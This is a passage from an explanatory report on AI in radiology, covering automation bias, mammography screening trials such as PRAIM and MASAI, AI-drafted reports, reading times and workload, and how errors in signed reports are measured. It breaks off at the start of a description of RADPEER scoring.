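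Taib and colleagues recommend adjusting the AI's marking threshold so that it misses fewer cancers, because their readers could dismiss false alarms. If a lower threshold cut the AI's misses from 150 to 100 and readers still caught 39% of them, the number of cancers missed by both would fall from 92 to 61. But more marks would make an unmarked mammogram more reassuring to readers. If they then caught only 20% of the AI's misses, 80 cancers would still get through. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study didn't dismiss false alarms so easily, so the best threshold may depend on who is reading.

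Training is popular, but little direct evidence supports it. Wu wants trainees to study cases where AI failed so they learn when to trust it. That seems sensible, but a short course probably won't be enough. The 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment received material on the AI's accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test, but still misjudged how much weight to give it. They also got no feedback on individual cases, and such feedback might be what teaches people when a program is wrong.

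Dratsch also proposed making users feel accountable for their decisions, which can make them try harder but doesn't help them identify which suggestions are wrong. A signature is meant to create this accountability, so laboratory studies that carry no risk of a lawsuit may overstate the bias. In the closest test of this idea, Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists financial incentives for accuracy, and the effect of AI on their performance didn't change significantly.

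Hall quotes an editorial on the Nottingham study in which Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients. This would reveal a drop in performance after a software update, which experienced radiologists might overlook. The tests wouldn't help radiologists catch a larger share of the AI's misses, but they would help keep the number of misses down.

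A more radical option is to stop asking radiologists to combine their judgment with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most of their cases would be best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, unless radiologists learned to use its predictions properly. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored that paper, and the physician Eric Topol have proposed several ways to divide the work. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. No radiologist would catch the AI's misses on the scans it handled alone, so all of those misses would reach patients. Delegation would find more disease only where the AI alone misses less than a radiologist would, with or without its help.

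## Whether radiologists with AI find more disease in practice

Wrong AI suggestions mislead radiologists in experiments, but many of those experiments included far more AI errors than radiologists see in a clinic. Live screening programs give a better idea of whether patients benefit overall. Researchers can count the cancers found per 1,000 women, the women recalled, and the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening appointment.

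### Why clinics and laboratories give different answers

Cancer is much rarer in a clinic than in most experiments, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, they missed 12% of the cancers.

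The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. However, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a simpler search experiment with a similar result. Misses rose from 7% when the target appeared 50% of the time to 30% when it appeared 1% of the time.

Responsibility for real patients may improve performance. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists performed better in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory, and they differed less from one another. The rarity of cancer in practice could make radiologists reluctant to call an image cancerous, while real stakes make them more careful. If both effects occur, no simple correction can turn a laboratory result into a clinical one.

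An AI mark is also less likely to be correct when cancer is rare. Suppose an AI program marks the mammograms of 90% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. If half the women in an experiment have cancer, 90% of the marked mammograms show cancer. If six in 1,000 women have it, as in typical screening, only about 5% of the marked mammograms do. Radiologists who get used to false marks may start to dismiss correct ones too.

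The software can also behave differently in a clinic than in a test. When 12 British screening sites ran Google's mammography AI in the background, its threshold needed resetting because the new data differed from the earlier data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### The first generation of mammography software

The computer-aided detection software the FDA approved for mammograms in 1998 had done well in tests on selected images. Researchers later examined about 430,000 screening mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which started using the software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, recalls and biopsies rose, but the number of cancers found hardly changed.

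| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| All cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found | 1.17 | 1.57 |

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells confined to a milk duct. It can become invasive, but some cases never would. Its share of the cancers found rose significantly, from 28.1% to 37.4%, although the separate changes in DCIS and invasive cancer could have been due to chance. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which was not statistically significant. Only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the researchers couldn't rule out a real benefit.

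Larger studies made it less likely that earlier ones had missed a benefit. NEJM Clinician summarizes a follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centers, in which recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at facilities that adopted the software, but sensitivity didn't change. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) then covered 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software, and recall rates were also similar. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience probably didn't explain the lack of benefit.

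Lehman and colleagues also studied 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. This difference is consistent with radiologists overlooking cancers that the software hadn't marked. But the researchers urged caution about this subgroup, and the software may have been used on harder cases.

A randomized trial in England, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), was more favorable. One reader with detection software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). But the trial had no group with one reader and no software, so it doesn't show how much the software contributed.

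### The German PRAIM study

The largest study of modern mammography AI is PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). It followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms. The German program uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a senior radiologist at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman.

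The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. It had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist first read the mammogram without any marks. If she called it normal, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious region, and she had to accept or reject the suggestion.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

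The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose when to use the AI software. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest because it had better tools for examining suspicious images and made consensus conferences easier. The group without AI therefore contained more women who were likely to have cancer, so the unadjusted figures understate the benefit of AI. Those figures were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4.

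Eisemann and colleagues corrected for which radiologists read each mammogram and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They also ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention and found almost no effect, as they should have. That makes the result more credible, but radiologists' choices could still have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Some of the researchers were from Vara.

More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which was not a statistically significant increase. Finding DCIS early could save some women from invasive cancer, but it could also lead to unnecessary treatment for others.

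### The Swedish MASAI trial

The MASAI trial assigned women at random, which avoided the problem of radiologists choosing their cases. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading. The AI gave each mammogram in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

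Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection and workload figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
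| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists using AI found more cancers with much less reading and few, if any, extra false alarms. Recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. This is stronger evidence than PRAIM's because the women were randomly assigned, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed much to begin with.

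The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so AI-supported reading met that standard, but the trial didn't show that it reduced interval cancers.

Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next appointment. Finding them earlier may make treatment easier, or some might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because finding a harmless cancer also raises it. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

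### How screening programs avoid relying on one reader

In these programs, a radiologist's mistake often doesn't determine what happens to the woman, because a second reader may catch a missed cancer and a consensus conference can overrule a false alarm. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 1,077 safety-net alerts, but only 541 of those women were recalled. MASAI dropped the second reader for most mammograms, keeping one for those the AI rated most likely to show cancer.

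Programs can also hide the AI's opinion until radiologists have given their own. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran AI alongside normal double reading for 10,889 women (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The readers saw the AI's opinion only when it recommended recall and they had not, which happened 1,345 times. After looking again at those cases, they recalled 55 more women, 11 of whom had cancer. They had already found cancer in 106 others.

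Four of those 11 women's mammograms had already gone to a third reader or a group discussion before the AI flagged them, so another human opinion had not been enough, at least the first time. Because the AI is used only after the normal process has finished, this design can't make radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have recalled women for, but it does add work. De Vries and colleagues estimated that using AI as the second reader for some other mammograms could save more work than this adds, but they only simulated that part.

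*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* says that radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study also didn't see the AI's results, and that mammograms with high AI scores went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, although the true difference could have been close to zero.

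In most US clinics, only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so the closest comparison is AI-STREAM, a South Korean screening study described in the same review. With AI, single radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. This suggests that modern AI can help even without a second reader. But older software also looked promising before large studies tested it in ordinary US practice, and this report has no comparable US result for the newer programs.

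### Results outside breast screening

Breast screening is an unusually good setting for AI because radiologists look for one disease on standardized images, and biopsies and cancer registries eventually reveal many of their errors. A chest X-ray can show many diseases, and often nobody establishes the correct answer. This may partly explain why the four commercial chest X-ray tools in the prospective study EMJ described didn't make radiologists more accurate.

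Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, is outside radiology but involves a similar visual search. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomized trials of software that marks possible polyps during the procedure. Both measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. With the software, this share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first trial, which had 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second, which had 1,058. The extra adenomas found in the first trial were mostly small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer.

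The same review reports a possible harm from routine AI use. In a before-and-after study, doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. Other changes over that period may explain the drop. If AI use was the cause, radiologists could also get worse at catching the AI's misses after years of using it. PRAIM wouldn't have detected this, because its data came from the early stages of AI use.

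AI seems to help less reliably when the task is open-ended. In a randomized trial, physicians working through written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to use much of what the model could offer, as did the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. The GPT-4 trial used an older model and no images, so it is only indirect evidence about software that drafts radiology reports.

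### What happens to the cancers AI misses

The screening results are consistent with the automation-bias experiments. Radiologists in a screening program could overlook more of the cancers the AI misses, as the Nottingham readers did, and still find more cancers overall, because the AI flags more cancers than it misses.

PRAIM allows a rough comparison of the two effects. Among women whose mammograms the AI had tagged normal, radiologists using the AI software found 20 cancers in 154,891 women, or 13 per 100,000, while those working without it found 25 in 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. At the second rate, radiologists using the software would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The safety net contributed to 204 cancer diagnoses. Even if automation bias caused the entire shortfall of 16, AI would still have helped find many more cancers than it caused radiologists to miss.

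This comparison is uncertain because the numbers are small, the women weren't randomly assigned, and a second reader might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alert. Radiologists using AI recalled a slightly larger share of the women tagged normal (1.2% versus 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they simply trusted the tag. The figures also exclude cancers that everyone missed, which may appear only years later.

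MASAI's reading rule creates a similar risk. In a retrospective study, the version of the AI used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the remaining cancers would get one reader instead of two, and that reader would know the AI had given them a lower score. Some interval cancers aren't visible at screening, so a second reader couldn't have found them all. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but did no better on interval cancers.

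Radiologists can also be wrong to reject the AI. PRAIM's radiologists dismissed 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women in those cases for two to three years to find out how many had cancer.

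## Reading time and workload when AI assists

The number of AI mistakes a radiologist catches depends partly on how long she can spend on each scan. If the software saves her time, she could spend longer on each scan or be assigned more scans to read.

### A growing queue

US radiologists are falling behind on reading scans. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute used Medicare claims to measure how long outpatient scans waited for an interpretation. The average wait rose from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported that the wait rose another 27% in 2024, to 177% above its 2014 level. Almost all of the increase came after 2021.

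The hours are a little misleading because Medicare claims generally record dates rather than times of day. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the share of scans radiologists read a day or more after the examination grew 2.5-fold between 2014 and 2023, but that they still read most scans the same day. A typical patient may therefore have noticed no change.

Over the decade, waits grew most for CT (381%) and MRI (278%), but in 2024 they grew by 35.4% for X-rays and only 4.5% for MRI. The researchers couldn't tell why. They thought it logical for radiologists to read CT and MRI first, partly because those scans earn more work RVUs, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*. If that is the reason, the scans left for later include chest X-rays, the main target of draft-report AI.

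The number of CT and MRI studies nearly doubled in the past decade while the number of radiologists changed little, according to a Stanford analysis that Morton describes in *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?* The population is aging, and older people have at least twice as many scans as others. Emergency physicians who lack time for a full examination also find it easier to order a scan, Eric Christensen of the Neiman Institute told Issue Number One in *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026).

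Radiologists are also changing jobs or leaving the profession more often. Keen reports in *Automation, not replacement* that annual US turnover rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022, and that about 19% of Europe's radiologists will retire within five years.

The Stanford group, led by Curtis Langlotz, estimated that AI could cut the radiologist hours needed for today's work by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. They expected growth in imaging to more than offset this, but the outcome depends heavily on the size of the saving. If all imaging kept doubling every ten years, it would grow by about 41% in five. Radiologists would then need about 5% fewer hours than now with a 33% saving, but 21% more with a 14% saving.

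### Marks, flags and measurements

Detection software can make reading slower, because the radiologist has to consider every mark. AuntMinnie reported that the Nottingham readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more. Some of that difference may come from the images, since a mammogram with four marks probably has more to look at.

In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Hardner, 2026), Langlotz also says that radiologists using detection and triage tools have to track down each detection and work out whether it is true. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and considers himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that AI adds to his mental load because he has to make more decisions every day.

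When detection software saves radiologists time, it may do so partly on images where it has missed something. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. Reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds for X-rays on which the AI found nothing and did not change for the others. Most X-rays without AI findings are normal, so reading them faster is sensible. But they also include every abnormal X-ray on which the AI found nothing, and those most need a careful human search.

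Triage software can speed up urgent reports without shortening the time spent reading each scan. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) examined software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. During working hours, the average time to a report for patients who had a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. Outside working hours it was already 44.8 minutes and hardly changed, probably because the queue was shorter and moving a scan to the front saved less time.

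Measurement software relieves radiologists of a tedious task. In a study of 390 patients that Medical Xpress (2022) reported, three chest radiologists interpreted CT scans 22.1% faster when a program had already labeled and measured the normal structures.

### Drafted reports

The best evidence on AI-drafted reports comes from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois that built its own model. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists began from an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists wrote before they had the model. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%. A control group of radiologists who didn't use the drafts got no faster over the same period.

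The radiologists edited the model's drafts before signing them. Their edits came to 31 words for every 100 in the draft on a typical chest X-ray, and 63 on other X-rays. Colleagues rated 400 reports that had started as model drafts and 400 that hadn't, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in accuracy. But the study wasn't randomized, and radiologists could choose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more on easy cases.

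The time radiologists think they save with AI can differ greatly from the time measured. Samir Abboud, Northwestern's chief of emergency radiology and a co-author of the study, said the tool had "doubled our efficiency", according to HealthDay's *AI can boost radiologists' efficiency without sacrificing accuracy*. The largest efficiency gain among the radiologists was about 40%.

Other studies have found larger savings, under conditions that make them harder to rely on:

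- *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* compared sessions of chest X-ray reporting with and without AI.
- The review of human and AI interpretation includes a chest X-ray study whose corresponding author worked for the model's developer.
- Khoobi and Siepmann (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tested eight readers in Aachen, half of them novices. They wrote free text, filled in a structured form, or edited a form that AI had already filled in.
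- *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* timed a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience on 30 cases.
- *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) relied on the times that readers themselves reported.

| Study | Images | Time without AI | Time with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | X-rays | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | 15.5% |
| *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* | Chest X-rays | 2 minutes (median) | 32 seconds (median) | 73% |
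| Developer-linked study in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* | Chest X-rays | 34 seconds | 20 seconds | 42% |
| Khoobi and Siepmann | Chest X-rays | 88 seconds (free text) or 37 seconds (form) | 25 seconds | 72% or 32% |
| *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* | Brain MRI | 86 seconds | 56 seconds | 35% |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | CT | 26 minutes | 13 minutes | 50% |

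The percentages aren't comparable. Across the studies, radiologists without AI took from 34 to 189 seconds per X-ray, so the researchers were evidently timing different things. The time saved also depends on what AI is compared with. In the Aachen study, AI drafts saved 63 seconds compared with free text, but 51 of those came from switching to a form, which requires no AI.

Companies' own figures are even weaker evidence. Cognita's 18% improvement in efficiency on chest X-rays comes from preliminary internal data (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*), although it is close to what Northwestern measured.

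Some reporting software starts from the radiologist's words instead of the image. Rad AI's first product writes the impression from dictated findings, and company co-founder Jeff Chang told Hardner that it saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. The radiologist still has to search the image before dictating the findings, so saving time this way shouldn't make the search less thorough. Rad AI expects its reporting products to reach 20% of the US market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026).

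### Where the saved time goes

If each study takes 20% less time, a radiologist can read 25% more of them in the same hours, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Northwestern's 15.5% time reduction would allow about 18% more. Chang told Hardner that saving an hour a day could raise productivity by 25% or more, but saving an hour of a nine-hour day allows only 12.5% more work. A 25% gain would require saving 1 hour and 48 minutes a day.

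She could also spend the time looking longer at difficult scans, calling other doctors, auditing the software or going home earlier. Chang hopes radiologists will have more time to analyze images and talk to the doctors who order them. Aidoc makes a similar promise for its drafting tool in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The announcement also lists automation bias as a known risk of such tools.

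Pay and management targets favor reading more images. A radiologist paid by the work RVU earns more for reading another chest X-ray but nothing extra for taking a second look at the same one. Radiologists told Issue Number One that they worry about how AI will change their work, and the article describes rising expectations that they will review more images in less time. Rad AI advertises that radiologists at a large Texas practice produced 25% more RVUs per hour with its software. The figure is the company's own, but it shows what Rad AI expects its customers to want.

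Salaried radiologists don't have the same personal incentive, but they still have a queue of scans to read. A department with hundreds of unread scans will find it hard to justify delaying them so that its radiologists can look longer at others. Doing so would sometimes be wrong, because delay also harms patients. Huang and colleagues describe a hospital patient whose X-ray showed a collapsed lung, which the care team noticed only 11 hours later, after the patient's oxygen level had fallen.

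Screening programs can save time without hurrying anyone, as the MASAI trial did by dropping the second reader for most mammograms.

### Errors signed per day

Adapting the earlier formula for missed cancers gives a simple model of what happens when radiologists use saved time to read more:

errors signed per day = reports × draft error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a radiologist signs 100 AI-drafted reports a day, 5% of the drafts contain an error, and she catches 80% of those errors. She would therefore sign one report with an error each day. The other rows change one or more of these invented numbers.

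| Reports per day | Draft error rate | Share caught | Errors signed per day | Errors per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 125 | 5% | 80% | 1.25 | 1 |
| 125 | 5% | 60% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 125 | 2.5% | 60% | 1.25 | 1 |

If the radiologist checks each report as well as before, reading 25% more of them adds only a quarter of an error a day, and no individual patient is at greater risk. Most of the harm comes from her catching 60% of the draft errors instead of 80%, which doubles the risk for every patient. To sign 125 reports and still let only one error through, she would have to catch 84%. If she still caught 60%, halving the draft error rate would only return the risk per patient to its original level.

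The 5% could be too low or too high, depending on what counts as an error. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers judged that AI reports had missed something in 18.5% of evaluations, and radiologists' own reports in 17.8%. The errors in the model therefore shouldn't be compared with zero, because a radiologist working alone makes mistakes too.

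An 80% catch rate is plausible for some errors. The review *For the record* reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of about 88%. But a doctor correcting a transcript usually remembers what she said, while a radiologist has no such memory to help her notice a finding the AI left out. The Nottingham readers caught only 39% of the cancers their software missed.

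### Does faster reading cause more errors?

Studies of AI assistance don't settle whether radiologists who speed up catch less, which is an assumption behind the sign-off model. In Nottingham, readers were quickest when the AI marked nothing, and they missed more cancers when it was wrong to mark nothing. In Aachen, readers made 97 quick eye movements over each image when editing an AI-filled form, compared with 205 when writing free text. Yet EMJ reported that AI-filled forms made readers more accurate in what appears to be the same experiment. Northwestern's radiologists got faster with no measured loss of accuracy.

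AI affects both speed and accuracy in all of these comparisons. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers could give radiologists the same drafts, with the same errors, and vary only how long they have for each.

Fatigue is a separate problem. A radiologist who goes from 100 reports to 125 in the same number of hours makes more decisions, and short laboratory sessions can't measure how well she checks a draft in the ninth hour of a shift. However, dictating less may make that hour easier.

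### What "AI-native" practices claim

Some companies now run their own radiology practices built around AI, instead of selling software to existing practices. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reported that these "AI-native" practices claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better.

One of them, Epsilon Health, says it has served more than 250,000 patients, processes more than 2,500 studies a day and is on track to review 1% of all daily US X-rays in 2026 (AuntMinnie, *Epsilon Health raises $27.6M for AI-native radiology practice*). Tripp Jones, an investor in the company, writes in *Investing in Epsilon Health* that scans are "interpreted 2-3x faster than before" and that an average radiologist reads 50 studies a day.

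Reading 2,500 studies a day would take 50 radiologists at 50 studies each, or 17 to 25 if they worked two to three times as fast. Neither account gives the number of radiologists at Epsilon, so the speedup can't be checked. A check would also have to allow for the type of scan, because a radiologist who reads only X-rays gets through far more than 50 a day without AI. Both accounts also leave out the most important figure, the number of errors that remain in the signed reports.

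Jones also says that every correction a radiologist makes becomes training data for Epsilon's models. These corrections could improve the drafts quickly, but only if radiologists have time to make them. If a hurried radiologist signs a draft that omits a nodule, the model may learn that the draft was right.

Radiology Partners, the largest conventional practice, is moving in the same direction. It has more than 3,600 radiologists and planned to introduce an AI-based operating system across its network, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Radiology Partners' Nina Kottler, M.D., on AI's Evolving Impact* (2025). The system comes from Cognita's parent, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, and Radiology Partners says Mosaic supports its affiliated practices. An organization that both develops drafting software and reads scans can test that software thoroughly, but it also profits from every extra scan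 its radiologists read.

### Protecting the time to check

The most direct safeguard is a cap on workload. Suppose AI allows a radiologist who used to read 100 studies a day to read 125, and her practice caps her at 110. She would have about 14% more time for each study than at 125, and the practice would still clear ten more studies a day than before. A cap that counted every study equally would encourage radiologists to pick easy ones, so a complex MRI would have to count for more than a chest X-ray. Work RVUs do this roughly, but they don't measure how much checking an AI draft needs.

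Caps cause delays, because the 15 studies the radiologist doesn't read stay in the queue. They make the most sense where a missed finding would do more harm than a delay, and where the practice can send the remaining studies to someone else.

Time logs are easier to collect, since reporting software already records when a radiologist opens and signs a study. They could reveal reviews too short to be real, but it is hard to decide how short is too short. In the study of AI-triaged worklists, the median time for a normal chest X-ray fell from two minutes to 12 seconds, and radiologists finished a quarter of these reports in eight seconds or less. Times that short could indicate either rubber-stamping or quick but real reviews. In the study of 18,680 chest X-rays, radiologists without AI spent an average of only 13.1 seconds on those the AI considered normal. An experienced radiologist may be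 able to search a normal chest X-ray that fast, particularly if she doesn't have to dictate anything.

Checking a report's text for errors can take much longer. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, radiologists spent between 109 and 193 seconds per report on this task alone. The reports were in Chinese, and the radiologists knew they were in a test, so the times aren't a standard for chest X-rays. But they suggest that a radiologist who signs a long CT report after 12 seconds hasn't read it closely, let alone compared it with the scan.

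A fixed minimum number of seconds would therefore be too strict for some images and too lenient for others. Comparing each radiologist's time with her own time on similar scans without AI would be better. For a CT scan, the software could also record whether she scrolled through every slice. If she skipped half of them, she can't have checked those slices for anything the draft omitted, however long the report was open.

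Even detailed logs record behavior, not attention. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used logs of whether radiologists hovered over the AI's result on scans for pulmonary embolism. On scans the AI had flagged, the median time to a final report was only about 7% shorter when they hovered than when they didn't, so time alone would hardly have shown who had looked at the result. Managers could also misuse the logs by making the fastest radiologist's times a target for everyone else.

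Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly. Evans and colleagues secretly added mammograms to a hospital's normal work, and a practice could do the same with drafts that contain known errors, including omissions. This would show when a review is too short to be effective. If a radiologist catches as many planted errors in 12 seconds as in 60, the shorter review is good enough for that kind of image. If she catches hardly any, her signature adds little to the draft, even if the log records a review.

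Reliable results take time, because a practice would need about 80 planted errors before a change in workload and 80 after it to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the share caught from 80% to 60%. If one draft in 100 contained a planted error, a radiologist who signed 125 reports a day would need 64 working days to see 80 of them. Pooling results from several radiologists would be quicker, but it could hide one who had stopped checking. The software would also have to intercept every report signed with a planted error before it reached the treating doctor.

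## How errors in signed reports are measured

Planting errors in drafts tests how well a radiologist checks them. To find out how many errors reach treating doctors, someone has to review signed reports and decide which are wrong.

### Errors, discrepancies and harmful misses

Suppose the report on the man with chest pain leaves out the nodule in his left lung, and a second radiologist who reads the same X-ray would have mentioned it. This is a discrepancy, meaning that two readers disagree and either could be right. It is an error only if the nodule was there and the first radiologist should have reported it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* prefers "discrepancy" for most such cases, because competent radiologists often have reasonable differences of opinion. The omission is a harmful miss if the nodule was cancer and the delay made the man's outcome worse, but not if the nodule was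 an old scar.

The error rate depends heavily on which discrepancies a researcher counts. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), senior radiologists reviewed residents' provisional reports on 993 urgent CT and MRI scans. They disagreed in some way with 14.5% of the reports, disagreed in a way that would change the patient's treatment with 5.6%, and found major discrepancies in 1.8%. Even a major discrepancy may do no harm if the final report corrects it in time.

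### Where the 3–5% figure comes from

Knowable Magazine puts the average human error rate in medical imaging at 3% to 5%, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. *Fundamentals of diagnostic error in imaging*, by Itri, Tappouni and colleagues, gave the same numbers years earlier. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* traces the percentage to the radiologist Leonard Berlin. The 40 million figure is 4% of an estimated one billion examinations a year.

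Berlin relied on three studies of ordinary practice from 1998 to 2004, led by Siegle, Borgstede and Soffa. All three measured how often a second radiologist disagreed with the first, so the well-known error rate is a discrepancy rate. It also includes disagreements over findings that a competent radiologist could easily have missed.

Studies that count only abnormal images find much higher error rates, often around 30%. L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist who researched errors from 1949 onward, explained the difference with an example. Suppose 10 of 100 X-rays show disease, and a radiologist misses three of those and reports disease on two normal ones. Her error rate is 5% across all the X-rays but 30% across those that show disease.

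Both figures are correct, but the first can hide a complete failure to check. A radiologist who signed all 100 X-rays as normal without opening them would be right 90% of the time.

The second figure can be large in studies of patients who turned out to have cancer. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* lists one study in which radiologists missed 19% of lung cancers on chest X-rays, with a median delay in diagnosis of 472 days. In another, 40% of patients with lung cancer had an earlier X-ray on which the tumor was visible but unreported.

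### How RADPEER works

Peer review is radiology's usual method for checking signed reports. The best-known US program is the American College of Radiology's RADPEER. By January 2019, 1,036 practices with 18,000 clinicians were using it, according to Radiology Business.

Suppose the man returns a month later for the follow-up CT scan. The radiologist who reads it also looks at his earlier X-ray and forms an opinion of the report on it. If she scores that report, her score counts as a peer review, according to the College's *RADPEER* page. The review takes little extra time because she was already going to look at the old images, but RADPEER can only cover patients who come back.

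She then chooses a score. The examples below come from the College's *RADPEER User Instructions*.

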